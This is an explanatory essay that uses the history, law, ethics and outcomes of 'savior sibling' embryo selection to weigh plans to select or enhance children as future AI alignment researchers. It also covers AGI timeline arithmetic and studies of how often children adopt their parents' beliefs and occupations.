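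### How the procedure works

Blood cells develop from stem cells, most of which are in the bone marrow. In beta thalassaemia, sickle cell anaemia and some other diseases, the body makes faulty blood cells or too few of them, and a transplant of healthy stem cells from a donor can cure the patient. The donor's tissue type has to match the patient's. Otherwise the patient's body may reject the new cells, or the new cells may attack the patient's body. Tissue type depends on a cluster of genes called HLA (human leukocyte antigen), and a full sibling has a 1 in 4 chance of an exact match.

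If nobody in the family matches, the parents can go through IVF. The clinic removes a cell from each embryo, usually three days after fertilisation, and tests it for the disease and the tissue type. When the baby is born, doctors collect stem cells from the blood in the umbilical cord and give them to the sick child. Shenfield, Pennings and colleagues say in *Taskforce 9*, a 2005 statement for Europe's main society of fertility specialists, that cord blood may be enough for children under about 25 kg, but that older children will need bone marrow, which a doctor draws from the donor's hip bone with a needle.

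A recessive disease appears only in children who inherit a faulty gene from both parents, so two healthy carriers have a 3 in 4 chance of a child without it. If the disease and the tissue type are inherited independently, the chance that an embryo is suitable is

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{3}{16} \approx 19\%$$

With ten embryos, the chance that at least one is suitable is $1 - (13/16)^{10}$, or about 87%. But many embryos never become babies. *Preimplantation genetic testing with HLA matching* covers 162 couples treated at a Brussels centre between 1998 and 2017. Only 16.5% of their embryos were suitable, and 414 rounds of treatment produced 60 matching children, so most of the couples never had a matching child.

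### From the Nashes to the House of Lords

Molly Nash, the daughter of an American couple, Lisa and Jack Nash, had Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease in which the bone marrow fails. Her brother Adam, born in August 2000, was the first child selected as an embryo for his tissue type. Doctors gave Molly his cord blood that autumn.

British clinics needed permission from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to tissue-type embryos. *Selecting Saviour Siblings* (Sheldon and Wilkinson, 2004) describes how the HFEA treated two similar families differently. Raj and Shahana Hashmi's son Zain had beta thalassaemia. They had already conceived naturally in the hope of a match, but the baby, though healthy, did not match. In December 2001 the HFEA agreed to let them use tissue typing under strict conditions. The sick child's illness had to be severe, the embryos had to be at risk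 of the same disease, the family had to have explored every other treatment, and doctors could plan to take only cord blood. The Hashmis then produced 14 embryos, and none matched. If each embryo has a 3 in 16 chance of being suitable, about one couple in 18 would have no suitable embryo among 14.

Michelle and Jayson Whitaker could not meet the condition about risk to the embryo because their son Charlie had not inherited his Diamond Blackfan anaemia. A new baby was therefore no more likely than any other to have it. The HFEA turned them down in 2002. It reasoned that testing might carry unknown risks, which were acceptable if the test protected the future child from disease but not if it helped only Charlie. The Whitakers went to a clinic in Chicago, and Charlie's brother Jamie, a perfect match, was born in June 2003.

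Sheldon and Wilkinson think the HFEA was confused about who benefits from a test. Testing only identifies an embryo that was already healthy, and all that embryo gains is the chance to be born. The Whitakers' embryo gained the same thing. This is the non-identity problem again, here used against a regulator that wanted to protect the child.

The HFEA dropped the condition in July 2004. Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA allow PGD for HLA tissue typing* quotes the HFEA's chair, Suzi Leather, as saying that the evidence did not show that removing a cell disadvantaged the resulting babies, and that donation between siblings carried low risks. In *New Guidance on Preimplantation Tissue Typing*, Baldwin (2004) told clinics of a less noticed change, that it might now be acceptable to plan to use the new child's bone marrow. Parents could therefore conceive a child with the intention that it would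 be a donor after its birth.

Meanwhile a campaign group, Comment on Reproductive Ethics, had gone to court over the Hashmis. The law allowed the HFEA to license tests of whether an embryo was "suitable" to place in a woman. The group's founder, Josephine Quintavalle, argued that "suitable" meant capable of becoming a healthy child. The HFEA answered that Shahana Hashmi could reasonably consider an embryo unsuitable if it could not help Zain. The group won in the High Court and lost in the Court of Appeal. In April 2005 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled unanimously for the HFEA in *Quintavalle v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*.

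The Lords decided who had the power to choose but did not rule on the ethics. According to *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"* (Dyer, 2005), they thought the HFEA's discretion was wide enough to cover selection for purely social reasons, though the HFEA was unlikely to allow it. Lord Brown expected Parliament to step in at once if it did. By the time of the ruling, the Hashmis had made six unsuccessful attempts at IVF.

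Parliament rewrote the law three years later. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Parliament legislates saviour sibling treatment* reports that the House of Commons rejected a ban on tissue typing by 342 votes to 163 and refused to limit the practice to life-threatening illnesses. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* permits tissue typing if a child of at least one of the parents has a serious medical condition that cord blood, bone marrow or other tissue from the new child could treat, but it excludes whole organs. The Act also lists every purpose for which a clinic may test an embryo. Predicting intelligence is not on the list, so a British clinic may not test embryos to find a likely alignment researcher.

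### The argument over using a child

Sheldon and Wilkinson note that banning the selection of savior siblings would let some children die when a transplant could have saved them. They conclude that opponents have to show that savior siblings suffer something worse, and they think nobody has shown this.

The most common objection appeals to Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. David King, director of the campaign group Human Genetics Alert, made it in *HGA calls on HFEA to ban the use of PGD* (2004), saying that creating a child simply as a means turns the child into an object, however good the end. Sheldon and Wilkinson give the familiar reply that parents have always had children for their own reasons, and ask only that parents also love the child for its own sake.

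*Effectiveness of preimplantation genetic testing in sickle cell disease* describes a centre where couples whose healthy embryos didn't match the sick sibling could decide whether to use one anyway. Parents who say yes evidently want a child as well as a donor. The alignment couple could similarly ask themselves whether they would still want a baby if every embryo had an ordinary score.

Opponents also fear a slippery slope to "designer babies". Sheldon and Wilkinson answer that a regulator can permit one purpose and forbid another. Britain's experience so far supports them, since the 2008 Act gives the regulator less discretion than the Lords had found in the old law. Their answer is weaker in the United States, which has no comparable regulator.

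On the child's welfare, Sheldon and Wilkinson accept that a girl might be hurt to learn why her parents chose her. But they compare her with a sister whom the parents had not selected and who could not help. That sister might grow up in a bereaved family and discover that she had been a great disappointment. Taylor-Sands (2015) goes further in *Summary of Saviour Siblings*, arguing that a child's welfare is inseparable from the family's. This argument supports savior siblings better than it supports the backup plan, because the donor grows up with her brother and the family can see whether he recovers.

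Shenfield and colleagues propose a "postnatal test," under which it is acceptable to create a child for some purpose if it is acceptable to use an existing child for it. Parents may volunteer an existing child as a marrow donor, so they may conceive a child to be one. In the society's view, they may not volunteer a child's kidney, so they may not conceive a child for that purpose either. The test also gives a sensible answer for AI alignment. Parents may interest an existing daughter in the work and hope she takes it up, but they may not force her into it, so they may conceive a daughter hoping she will choose it but not intending to force her. The test is less useful for judging the selection itself, because nobody selects an existing child.

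The case for savior siblings also rests on how directly the child can help save a brother or sister, which is unusual. Shenfield and colleagues put the success rate of transplants at up to 90% for thalassaemia, though lower for some leukaemias. No child born under the backup plan would have anything like that chance of saving someone, so its defenders can't simply use the same argument that opponents must justify letting someone die.

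### What became of the children

Nobody seems to have a full count of savior siblings. The laboratory that tested the Nashes' embryos had recorded 569 matching births by 2023, so the worldwide total is probably well above that.

Transplants from savior siblings have had good results. *The First Asian, Single-Center Experience of Blastocyst Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis* reports 15 matching births at a Thai centre and 12 transplants, all of which succeeded. *Experience of Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis with HLA Matching* describes seven couples at a Spanish hospital. Only two had a baby, but both sick siblings then had successful transplants. These groups are small, and more reliable figures come from ordinary siblings who happened to match. *Why, Who, When, and How?* describes a survey of 1,000 such transplants for sickle cell disease, in which 95% of the children survived.

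Much less is known about how savior siblings feel. Shenfield and colleagues asked in 2005 for careful follow-up and a register, because only research could settle the worries about psychological harm. There still seems to be no published psychological study of savior siblings themselves, only a handful of family interviews. One mother told reporters that her son Max, whose cells had treated his sister Megan, was "loved for being him and not for what he has done". She may well be right, but Max was still a baby and too young to say how he felt.

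Research on ordinary sibling donors is the nearest substitute for research on savior siblings. *The policy statement of the American academy of pediatrics*, an article on adapting American donor rules for Britain, cites research in which about a third of donors felt that doctors and relatives had given them little chance to say no. Donors also reported more anxiety and lower self-esteem than siblings who had not donated. However, a New Zealand review, *Audit of Psychosocial and Palliative Care Support for Children*, says that donors' wellbeing depends heavily on whether the transplant succeeds. Donors tend to be happier and have higher self-esteem if it does, and may blame themselves if the patient dies.

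It is hard to tell how much of the distress comes from donating. *Parent proxy assessment of sibling quality of life* cites a study of 44 siblings of transplant survivors in which a third had moderate to severe post-traumatic stress reactions, but a child can be traumatised by a sister's illness without donating anything to her. Savior siblings may also wonder whether they would exist without the illness, which ordinary donors never have to do, though those who gave only cord blood have no memory of a needle or of family pressure. The finding about failed transplants seems the most relevant to enhanced people. If donors blame themselves for a death they could not prevent, someone whose parents hoped he would help save humanity might blame himself if alignment research went badly.

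### Using cells and needing cooperation

Cord blood serves its purpose soon after birth, and the child doesn't have to agree or do anything. A boy whose cord blood cured his sister can grow up to dislike her, and she will still be cured. A child conceived to work on alignment would have to study for about twenty years, choose the field over others and keep working in it. The parents' purpose would remain unfulfilled throughout childhood, giving them a continuing reason to push the child. Parents of a savior sibling usually have no such reason after the transplant.

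Sometimes the sick child needs more than cord blood. Max Matthews, born in July 2009, was the donor in the first case that doctors carried out entirely in Britain. Progress Educational Trust's *First saviour sibling stem cell transplant performed in UK* describes how they used marrow from Max, then about a year old, as well as his cord blood. In the Thai series, four of the 12 transplants involved marrow, from donors between one and six years old.

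This is a closer parallel to the backup plan, because the family now wants something from a person who can object. It is also where the law protects the child most. *Born to donate*, an article on regulating the practice in Latin America, points out that taking a baby's marrow does not treat the baby, so it is harder to justify than ordinary treatment that parents consent to. Courts have usually asked whether the donor benefits too. In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), a Kentucky court let surgeons take a kidney from a man who could not consent, because he depended on the brother who needed it. In *Curran v. Bosze* (1990), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to order marrow tests on young twins whose father wanted them to help their half-brother. The judges thought that a donor benefits psychologically only if donor and patient know each other as family, and the twins hardly knew their half-brother.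 The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends an independent advocate for any child doctors are considering as a donor.

Sheldon and Wilkinson have little doubt that British courts would have allowed doctors to take marrow from Jamie Whitaker for Charlie. Unlike an adult's refusal, a young child's is therefore not always decisive. In *McFall v. Shimp* (1978), a Pennsylvania judge called a man's refusal to give marrow to his dying cousin morally indefensible but would not order him to donate.

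Enhanced people would be adults before anyone needed their research, so they could refuse as firmly as Shimp did. As children, though, they would have less protection than savior siblings. A doctor who wants a child's marrow has to ask permission for a specific procedure, and an advocate can intervene. Parents could spend fifteen years steering a daughter towards computer science without anyone appointing an advocate for her.

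Pressuring enhanced children would also achieve less than pressuring savior siblings. A reluctant donor's marrow works as well as a willing donor's, but a reluctant researcher is unlikely to have the ideas the plan depends on.

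## How long enhanced children take to grow up, and what AI may do by then

Parents who select an embryo at the end of 2026 can expect a baby in the autumn of 2027. She will turn 20 in 2047 and 30 in 2057. Even very gifted people rarely influence a field much before 20, and other researchers need time to absorb their ideas, so 30 may be a more realistic age to expect an impact. Benson-Tilsen is a little more hopeful, because John von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20.

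Those dates apply to embryo selection. The plan depends on stronger methods, and if those take ten years to develop, the first strongly enhanced people will turn 20 in about 2057 and 30 in about 2067. Even the people who want to build the technology expect this to be too late. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the chance of an earlier AI takeover at more than 50%, and GeneSmith separately thinks AGI, though not necessarily a takeover, is more than 90% likely to come first if AI development continues on its current course.

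The delay objection is that the plan is too slow for a danger this close. Benson-Tilsen answered it in the *FAQ* in August 2026, conceding that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. But he doesn't think anyone should be very confident that it will, and he argues that the chance of it taking longer is worth more than people assume.

### What ten years are worth

His calculation starts from a fixed chance $h$ that AGI arrives in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it stays away for $t$ years is then $(1-h)^t$. Suppose that AGI would be fatal, and that enhanced people will make the world safe in year 50. Speeding up the technology so that they do it in year 40 makes a difference only if AGI would have arrived between those dates. The chance of that is

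$$(1-h)^{40} - (1-h)^{50}$$

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the difference is 0.129 − 0.077, or about 5 percentage points. In 87% of futures, AGI arrives within 40 years and the help comes too late on either schedule. In about 8%, AGI hasn't arrived by year 50, so either schedule is soon enough. At 10% a year, the difference is about 1 percentage point.

These figures assume that the enhanced generation succeeds. To drop that assumption, let $p$ be the chance that its help prevents a catastrophe, and $d$ the chance that AGI would otherwise cause one. The benefit becomes

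$$d \times p \times \left[(1-h)^{40} - (1-h)^{50}\right]$$

If $d$ is 50% and $p$ is 20%, which are only guesses, the 5 points shrink to about 0.5 and the single point to 0.1. Cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would still be a bargain at the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that GeneSmith and kman expect to spend. But $p$ has to account for everything that could go wrong, including the possibility that few enhanced people take an interest in the problem.

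Benson-Tilsen had worked out a fuller version under his forum name, TsviBT, in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). In that model, enhanced people achieve nothing for 20 years after the method is invented. They then complete ten successive stages of alignment research, averaging two years each, so on average they solve alignment 40 years after the invention. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 20 reduces it by 3.2. He warns that these results also need scaling down for the chance that the group fails or that AGI isn't fatal.

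The model also assumes that the plan does not affect when AGI arrives. This simplifies the mathematics, but it leaves out the enhanced people who go into capabilities research and bring AGI closer.

A fixed yearly chance of AGI is also a simplification. Few people who expect AGI by 2030 would still give it the same yearly chance if it hadn't arrived by 2045, because they would conclude that it was much harder than they had thought. At a fixed 20% a year, which gives AGI a better than even chance of arriving by the end of 2030, the ten-year speedup is worth only about 0.01 percentage points before any scaling down. Because that figure depends on the chance staying fixed, it doesn't settle the question in favor of the delay objection.

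Suppose someone is 80% sure that the yearly chance of AGI is 20%, but allows a 20% chance that AGI is very hard and the yearly chance is only 2%. They would then put the chance of AGI within 15 years at 82%. The speedup is still worth about 1.6 percentage points to them, nearly all of it from the futures in which AGI is hard. So Benson-Tilsen's conclusion holds even for people who expect AGI quite soon, as long as they allow a real chance that they are badly wrong.

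### A pause needs something to wait for

Benson-Tilsen wants a pause first, but he compares a pause without a long-term plan to bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull. He argues that if enhanced people are the only long-term solution, getting them a year earlier is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. He had made nearly the same argument in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023).

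A successful ban would help the plan far more than developing the enhancement technology faster. If governments cut the yearly chance of AGI from 5% to 1%, the chance of getting through 40 years without it would rise from 13% to 67%. Developing the enhancement technology ten years sooner would still add about 6 percentage points.

But a ban would have to last for decades, and some people who take the danger seriously think that is far too long. Nick Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that in his model of when to launch superintelligence, the best delay is often months or single-digit years. The model weighs the risk of extinction against the near certainty that everyone alive will die within decades unless superintelligence greatly extends their lives. It favours launching soon if progress on safety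 is very fast, because the risk drops quickly anyway, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Someone who cares more about future generations than about extending the lives of people alive today would accept a longer delay. Benson-Tilsen could also reply that enhanced researchers are meant to make waiting more useful. If alignment research is nearly stuck now but would move quickly once they grew up, a long pause would help. That reply works only if a good many of them choose to do the research.

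### Enhancing adults instead

Making living adults more intelligent could avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says this would be better if it worked, and that he would probably drop reprogenetics to join an effort to do it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such an effort, he expects adult enhancement to take decades too.

His main reason is that billions of people already carry different combinations of genes, so researchers can estimate which variants increase intelligence without running an experiment. Nobody has comparable data on brain implants or drugs that might make an adult much more intelligent. A researcher would have to treat a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for a single result. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver cells, drugs or electrodes on a large scale.

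These are good reasons to doubt that adult enhancement is close, but enhanced children would still take just as long to grow up. Benson-Tilsen also argues that the field is neglected, and he asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up intelligence amplification. That is a fair point about where one more person makes the most difference, although being third matters little if the work will finish too late.

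### The FAQ's doubts after the autumn of 2026

Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons to doubt that AGI is near. First, AI systems get most of their abilities from imitating enormous amounts of human work, and they remain poor at forming new concepts. Second, AI speeds up coding, but the most important AI research is limited by a lack of ideas.

The first of these has become harder to defend since August. In September, 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Kakaes in *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch from Quanta Magazine. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude had no human proof to imitate. The proof is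 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

Benson-Tilsen can still say that proving a theorem is different from inventing a concept. He has said that he would be surprised, and alarmed, if mathematicians began to take new concepts from an AI's reasoning and build further theory on them. The Riemann proof is a poor test of this, because nobody can read it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". He also guided the search himself, although he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent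 checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (eChai, 2026) reports that days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao described how a company might solve that problem with AI and add almost nothing to mathematics.

The more important difference for alignment may be that a computer can check a proof, while no program can check whether an idea for controlling a superintelligence is right. Success in mathematics may therefore not carry over to alignment. Still, the claim that AI does well only at tasks people have already shown it how to do looks much weaker than it did in August.

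The second doubt has held up better. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. That is rapid progress, but on fairly short tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested something closer to what Benson-Tilsen has in mind by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

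However, AI may only need to get good enough at AI research to speed up work on its remaining weaknesses, as the researcher Abram Demski argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with Benson-Tilsen. Demski had noticed that language models explained textbook mathematics well but made basic mistakes on anything new, and he thought better training would probably fix this. The autumn's results suggest that he was largely right about mathematics.

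A reader of the *FAQ* proposed an intermediate scenario in which AI systems start building their own successors in about 2031, but progress slowly because each round of learning requires training a new model. They might then take many years to find a faster method. Benson-Tilsen found parts of this plausible. In this scenario, AI would be doing its own research throughout the first enhanced children's school years.

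### Forecasts

In 2023 TsviBT gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years and thought it as likely as not to arrive by around 2075, when people born in 2037 would be about 38. He stressed that these forecasts were very rough. Demski put the chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at about 50%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November 2026 that he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, when a child selected now would be two or three.

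Even Ege Erdil, a researcher known for long AI forecasts, has shortened them considerably. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier dialogue about when AI could replace people in almost all remote jobs, Erdil estimated 40 years. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, though the two questions aren't identical. By 2040, the first children selected now will be about 13.

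After this autumn, a median of 2075 is hard to defend. The *FAQ*'s weaker claim, that nobody should be more than 80% sure of AGI within 15 years, is easier to defend and is enough for the calculation.

### A purpose that may expire

The argument over existential risk tends to leave out what the same arithmetic means for the child. The table shows how likely AGI is to arrive before she reaches various ages, at the two yearly rates Benson-Tilsen uses.

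| Milestone | Year | AGI comes first, at 5% a year | AGI comes first, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child selected now turns 10 | 2037 | 43% | 69% |
| Child selected now turns 20 | 2047 | 66% | 89% |
| Child selected now turns 30 | 2057 | 80% | 96% |
| Child born in 2037 by stronger methods turns 30 | 2067 | 88% | 99% |

Even at the lower rate, the job her parents had in mind will probably be gone before she is old enough to take it or turn it down. Either AGI will have gone very badly and left nobody to do the job, or someone, quite possibly an AI, will have solved alignment without her. One critic in *If somehow international cooperation gives us a pause on going full AGI* would rather prepare AI systems to safely take over most alignment work and finish it than rely on gene editing, partly because of the time lag. The job could disappear even without AGI, since a less capable system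 could do a junior researcher's work.

Much of the ethical case for having such a child rested on her freedom to refuse alignment work. If that work disappears when she is eleven, she never gets to refuse it, and nobody finds out whether her parents would have accepted her refusal. She may be better off, since the pressure to do the work disappears too, but she will still have had the childhood her parents planned for her. If a boy's parents filled his afternoons with mathematics to prepare him for alignment work, there would be about a two-in-three chance, at the lower rate, that the job would no longer exist when he turned 20. Parents who give their children a broad education risk much less.

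The couple who decided to have a child only because of AI should therefore ask themselves, before starting IVF, whether they would still want her if the alignment problem were solved by her fifth birthday. Parents of a savior sibling can at least tell the child that the transplant worked, but this couple might have to tell their daughter that they had her to do work that AI finished while she was at primary school.

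If AGI arrives late or governments have banned it, alignment will still need work when an enhanced child grows up. The plan matters most in those futures, and the pressure on her would also be greatest. A sponsor who believed that getting her help a year earlier was worth as much as a year of pause would have a reason to push her into research at 16 instead of 22. Governments might also have kept the ban in place while waiting for her generation, which would make it much harder for her to say that she would rather do something else.

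## How often children take up their parents' values, causes and occupations

Most American teenagers share their parents' religion and political party, but far fewer children go into their parents' line of work. A couple who hope that their daughter will become an alignment researcher need her to share their worry about AI and also to build a career on it, and the evidence suggests that they are much more likely to pass on the worry than the career.

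### Religion and party

In 2019 pollsters surveyed 1,811 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, each with one parent. According to Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children*, 81% of parents who were Republican or leaned Republican had teenagers who favored the same party, as did 89% of parents who were Democratic or leaned Democratic. In religion, 82% of Protestant parents and 81% of Catholic parents had teenagers who shared their affiliation, and 86% of parents with no religion had teenagers who also had none.

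Parents who cared more about passing on their religious views did not seem to be much more successful at it. In 2022, 70% of White evangelical parents told Pew it was very or extremely important that their children grow up to share their religious beliefs, compared with 8% of parents with no religion. But 80% of evangelical parents had evangelical teenagers, no higher than the share of non-religious parents whose teenagers were also non-religious. Effort may still matter, since evangelical teenagers probably meet more people who might draw them away from their parents' views.

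These teenagers were still living at home, and the figures for adults are mostly lower. In a 2015 survey, 79% of adults raised Protestant were still Protestant, but only 62% of those raised Catholic were still Catholic. Whether the parents agree also matters. Among adults raised by one Protestant and one Catholic parent, 38% were Protestant, 29% were Catholic and 26% had no religion. If only one member of the alignment couple really cares about AI, their daughter is probably less likely to care about it.

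A party label can also mean little. Pew's figures include teenagers who only leaned towards a party. Deseret News reported that in a later survey by the Public Religion Research Institute, more than half of teenagers named no party, though nearly nine in ten of those who named one shared it with their parents.

The political scientist M. Kent Jennings and his colleagues followed families for much longer. They first interviewed American high school students and their parents in 1965. *Passing political views to the next generation*, from ICPSR, which archives the data, lists further rounds in 1973, 1982 and 1997, by which time the students had children old enough to compare with them. Jennings and his colleagues concluded in 2009 that parents' influence on their children's choice of party remained after controlling for many other factors. Such studies typically find a correlation of 0.3 to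 0.6 between a parent's party and a child's. Squaring these correlations shows that 9% to 36% of the variation in children's party allegiance is associated with their parents' allegiance.

But children can match their parents without having learned anything from them. Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, imagine a son who becomes a Republican because he wrongly believes his parents are Democrats and wants to be different. To count such cases, they used two American surveys in which children reported both their own party and what they thought their parents' was. In the 1988 survey, about 70% were right about their mother's party, and about two thirds of those shared it:

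$$0.70 \times 0.67 \approx 0.47$$

In the first survey, 47% of children knew their mother's party and adopted it, 23% knew it and rejected it, and 18% adopted a party they wrongly believed was hers. In the second survey, from the 2000s, the share who knew and adopted it was 49%.

This is much lower than Pew's 81% to 89%, but the surveys measured different things. The 1988 survey used a five-point scale, so a daughter who usually supported Democrats did not count as matching a mother who always did. The children in it were also about 35 on average, and many had had time to change their minds.

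Children who had heard a lot of political talk at home were better at identifying their mother's party but no more likely to adopt it. Children who felt that their parents listened to them and would help them were more likely to adopt what they took to be their parents' party, though they were no better at identifying it. These are correlations, and children may find their parents more supportive because they agree with them. Still, they suggest that if the couple talk about AI at every dinner, their daughter will know their views better but be no more likely to share them.

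### What keeps the Amish together

Some groups keep a large majority of their children. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that at least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults. The Amish now number about 421,200 in North America, and the population doubles roughly every 20 years. Almost none of this growth comes from converts. Cory Anderson, who studies Amish demography, told Penn State that he had found only 154 converts in the past 70 or 80 years.

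People stay Amish for practical reasons as well as religious ones. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* describes a community that rejects higher education, car ownership and the Internet. The Amish marry at about 21, and women have six children on average. Half the population is under about 20, so a teenager has plenty of Amish friends and possible spouses. Someone who leaves has to find new work and a new social life with little formal schooling. Anderson notes that even those who leave tend to stay close by. It is hard to tell which of these factors matters most, but defection rates differ between communities, which suggests that local circumstances matter as well as doctrine.

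Families who worry about AI could not copy the Amish, because their children would need the university education and the computers that the Amish avoid. At university they would also meet people with other ideas and other jobs to offer. The Amish parents in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* feared that even high school would draw their children away. Amish retention is also a looser standard than the backup plan needs, because carpenters and farmers both count as successes, while the alignment couple are hoping for one particular job.

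### Separating genes from upbringing

Parents give their children both genes and a home, so a resemblance between parent and child could come from either. Researchers separate the two by studying twins and adopted children.

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes probably influence it. In the simplest version of the method, $r_{MZ}$ is the correlation between identical twins and $r_{DZ}$ the correlation between fraternal twins. The shares of variation due to genes ($h^2$) and to the upbringing that twins have in common ($c^2$) are then

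$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad c^2 = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}$$

If the correlation is 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, for example, genes account for 40% of the variation, shared upbringing for 20%, and unshared experiences and measurement error for the other 40%. The method assumes that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins. If they do, it overstates the influence of genes.

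*Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) is a twin study of children, adolescents and adults. It found no genetic influence on political attitudes before early adulthood. The influence of the shared home, including what parents taught, grew markedly between ages 9 and 17. But among people in their early twenties who had left home, genes had a sizeable influence, which stayed about the same for the rest of their lives.

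Parents' influence therefore seems to be near its peak when a child chooses a university course, and to weaken over the years she would have to stay in the field. However, *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* found that in 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30, both parents still influenced most of the seven attitudes measured, through genes and upbringing. Upbringing mattered most for general political orientation and belief in equality, and genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism.

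Parents also influence their children through the genes they pass on. A daughter whose parents chose her embryo for its predicted IQ still gets half her genes from each of them, so she should resemble them in temperament about as much as any other child would. She might therefore share the traits that led them to worry about AI, but those traits are unlikely to make her worry about AI in particular.

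### Parents' occupations

Adoption allows a more direct test. If an adopted child takes after the parents who raised her, upbringing is the likely reason, and if she takes after biological parents she never knew, the likely reason is genes or the womb. Sweden keeps records on all four parents, so Lindquist, Sol and Van Praag (2012), in *Why Do Entrepreneurial Parents Have Entrepreneurial Children?*, could estimate both influences at once with the equation

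$$E_{\text{child}} = a_0 + a_1 E_{\text{biological}} + a_2 E_{\text{adoptive}}$$

where each $E$ is 1 for someone who at some time earned most of their income from a business they owned, and 0 for anyone else. For a parental pair, $E$ is 1 if either parent did so.

Among 412,183 people who grew up with their biological parents, having an entrepreneur as a parent raised the chance of becoming one by 11.6 percentage points, or about 60%. Among 3,941 adoptees, having an entrepreneur as an adoptive parent raised the chance by about 45%, and having one as a biological parent raised it by about 20%. Upbringing mattered about twice as much as factors before birth.

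The method would give the wrong answer if social workers had placed entrepreneurs' babies with other entrepreneurs. They tried to match children to adoptive parents by intellect and appearance, but in the data, entrepreneurs' babies were no more likely than other babies to go to entrepreneurs. A more serious flaw is that 20% to 25% of the children were at least a year old when they reached their adoptive homes, which may make upbringing look slightly less important than it was.

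Few of these children took over the family firm. Only 2.2% of all entrepreneurs in the data started out in a parent's industry in the same year that the parent stopped. Lindquist and colleagues suspect that parents act as role models, because children followed entrepreneurial parents of their own sex more than those of the opposite sex.

Twin studies seem to contradict this, though the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Three of them attributed roughly 40% of the variation in entrepreneurship to genes, and two of those found no significant effect of shared upbringing. But the correlation between a parent's entrepreneurship and a child's was only about 0.12 in the Swedish data, which amounts to just over 1% of the variation. A study of about a thousand pairs of twins could easily miss an effect of that size, even though it raises a child's chances of becoming an entrepreneur by half.

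### Why twenty times the usual chance can still be small

Politics is a much rarer occupation. Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, looked at who had stood for election in Sweden between 1982 and 2014, mostly for local councils. Among nearly two million people who grew up with their biological parents, only 2.27% had ever stood. Having a parent who had been a candidate raised the chance by about 5 percentage points. Candidates' children were around three times as likely as the average Swede to stand, but more than nine in ten of them never did. In the adoption data, about half of the parents' influence came from upbringing and about half from factors before birth.

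Alignment research is far rarer than standing for a local council. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people of comparable ability and education go into it, and that having parents who care about it makes someone twenty times as likely to do so. The chance is then

$$20 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{500}$$

Twenty times is a much larger effect than Lindquist and colleagues found for business or Oskarsson and colleagues found for politics. Even so, 499 of every 500 such children would do something else. About 350 children would be needed for an even chance of producing at least one researcher, and about 1,500 for a 95% chance.

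Party allegiance shows the opposite pattern. In Pew's survey, 81% of Republican parents had Republican teenagers, compared with at most 11% of Democratic parents, so teenagers with a Republican parent were at least seven times as likely to be Republican as those with a Democratic parent. That multiple is smaller than twenty, but it produces a large majority because being a Republican is common to begin with.

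The share of children who go into alignment would depend as much on the starting rate as on how many times parents multiply it, as some invented numbers illustrate. If 1 in 1,000 comparable people would do the work anyway, a twentyfold increase gives 1 in 50, and a sponsor with a few hundred children could reasonably hope for several researchers. If the starting rate were 1 in 10,000, parents would have to make their children a thousand times as likely to choose alignment to get a tenth of them into it. Research on ordinary families has found no effect close to that size.

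### From old identities to a new cause

Pew's percentages don't apply directly to a cause like AI alignment, because working on alignment demands more than calling oneself a Catholic or a Democrat. Most Catholic parents have Catholic teenagers, but very few have a son who becomes a priest. A teenager can adopt her parents' religion or party without giving anything up, and she will find churches, schools, relatives and friends who support her. To work on alignment, she would have to study for years and give up other careers, and she may know nobody else her age who is interested.

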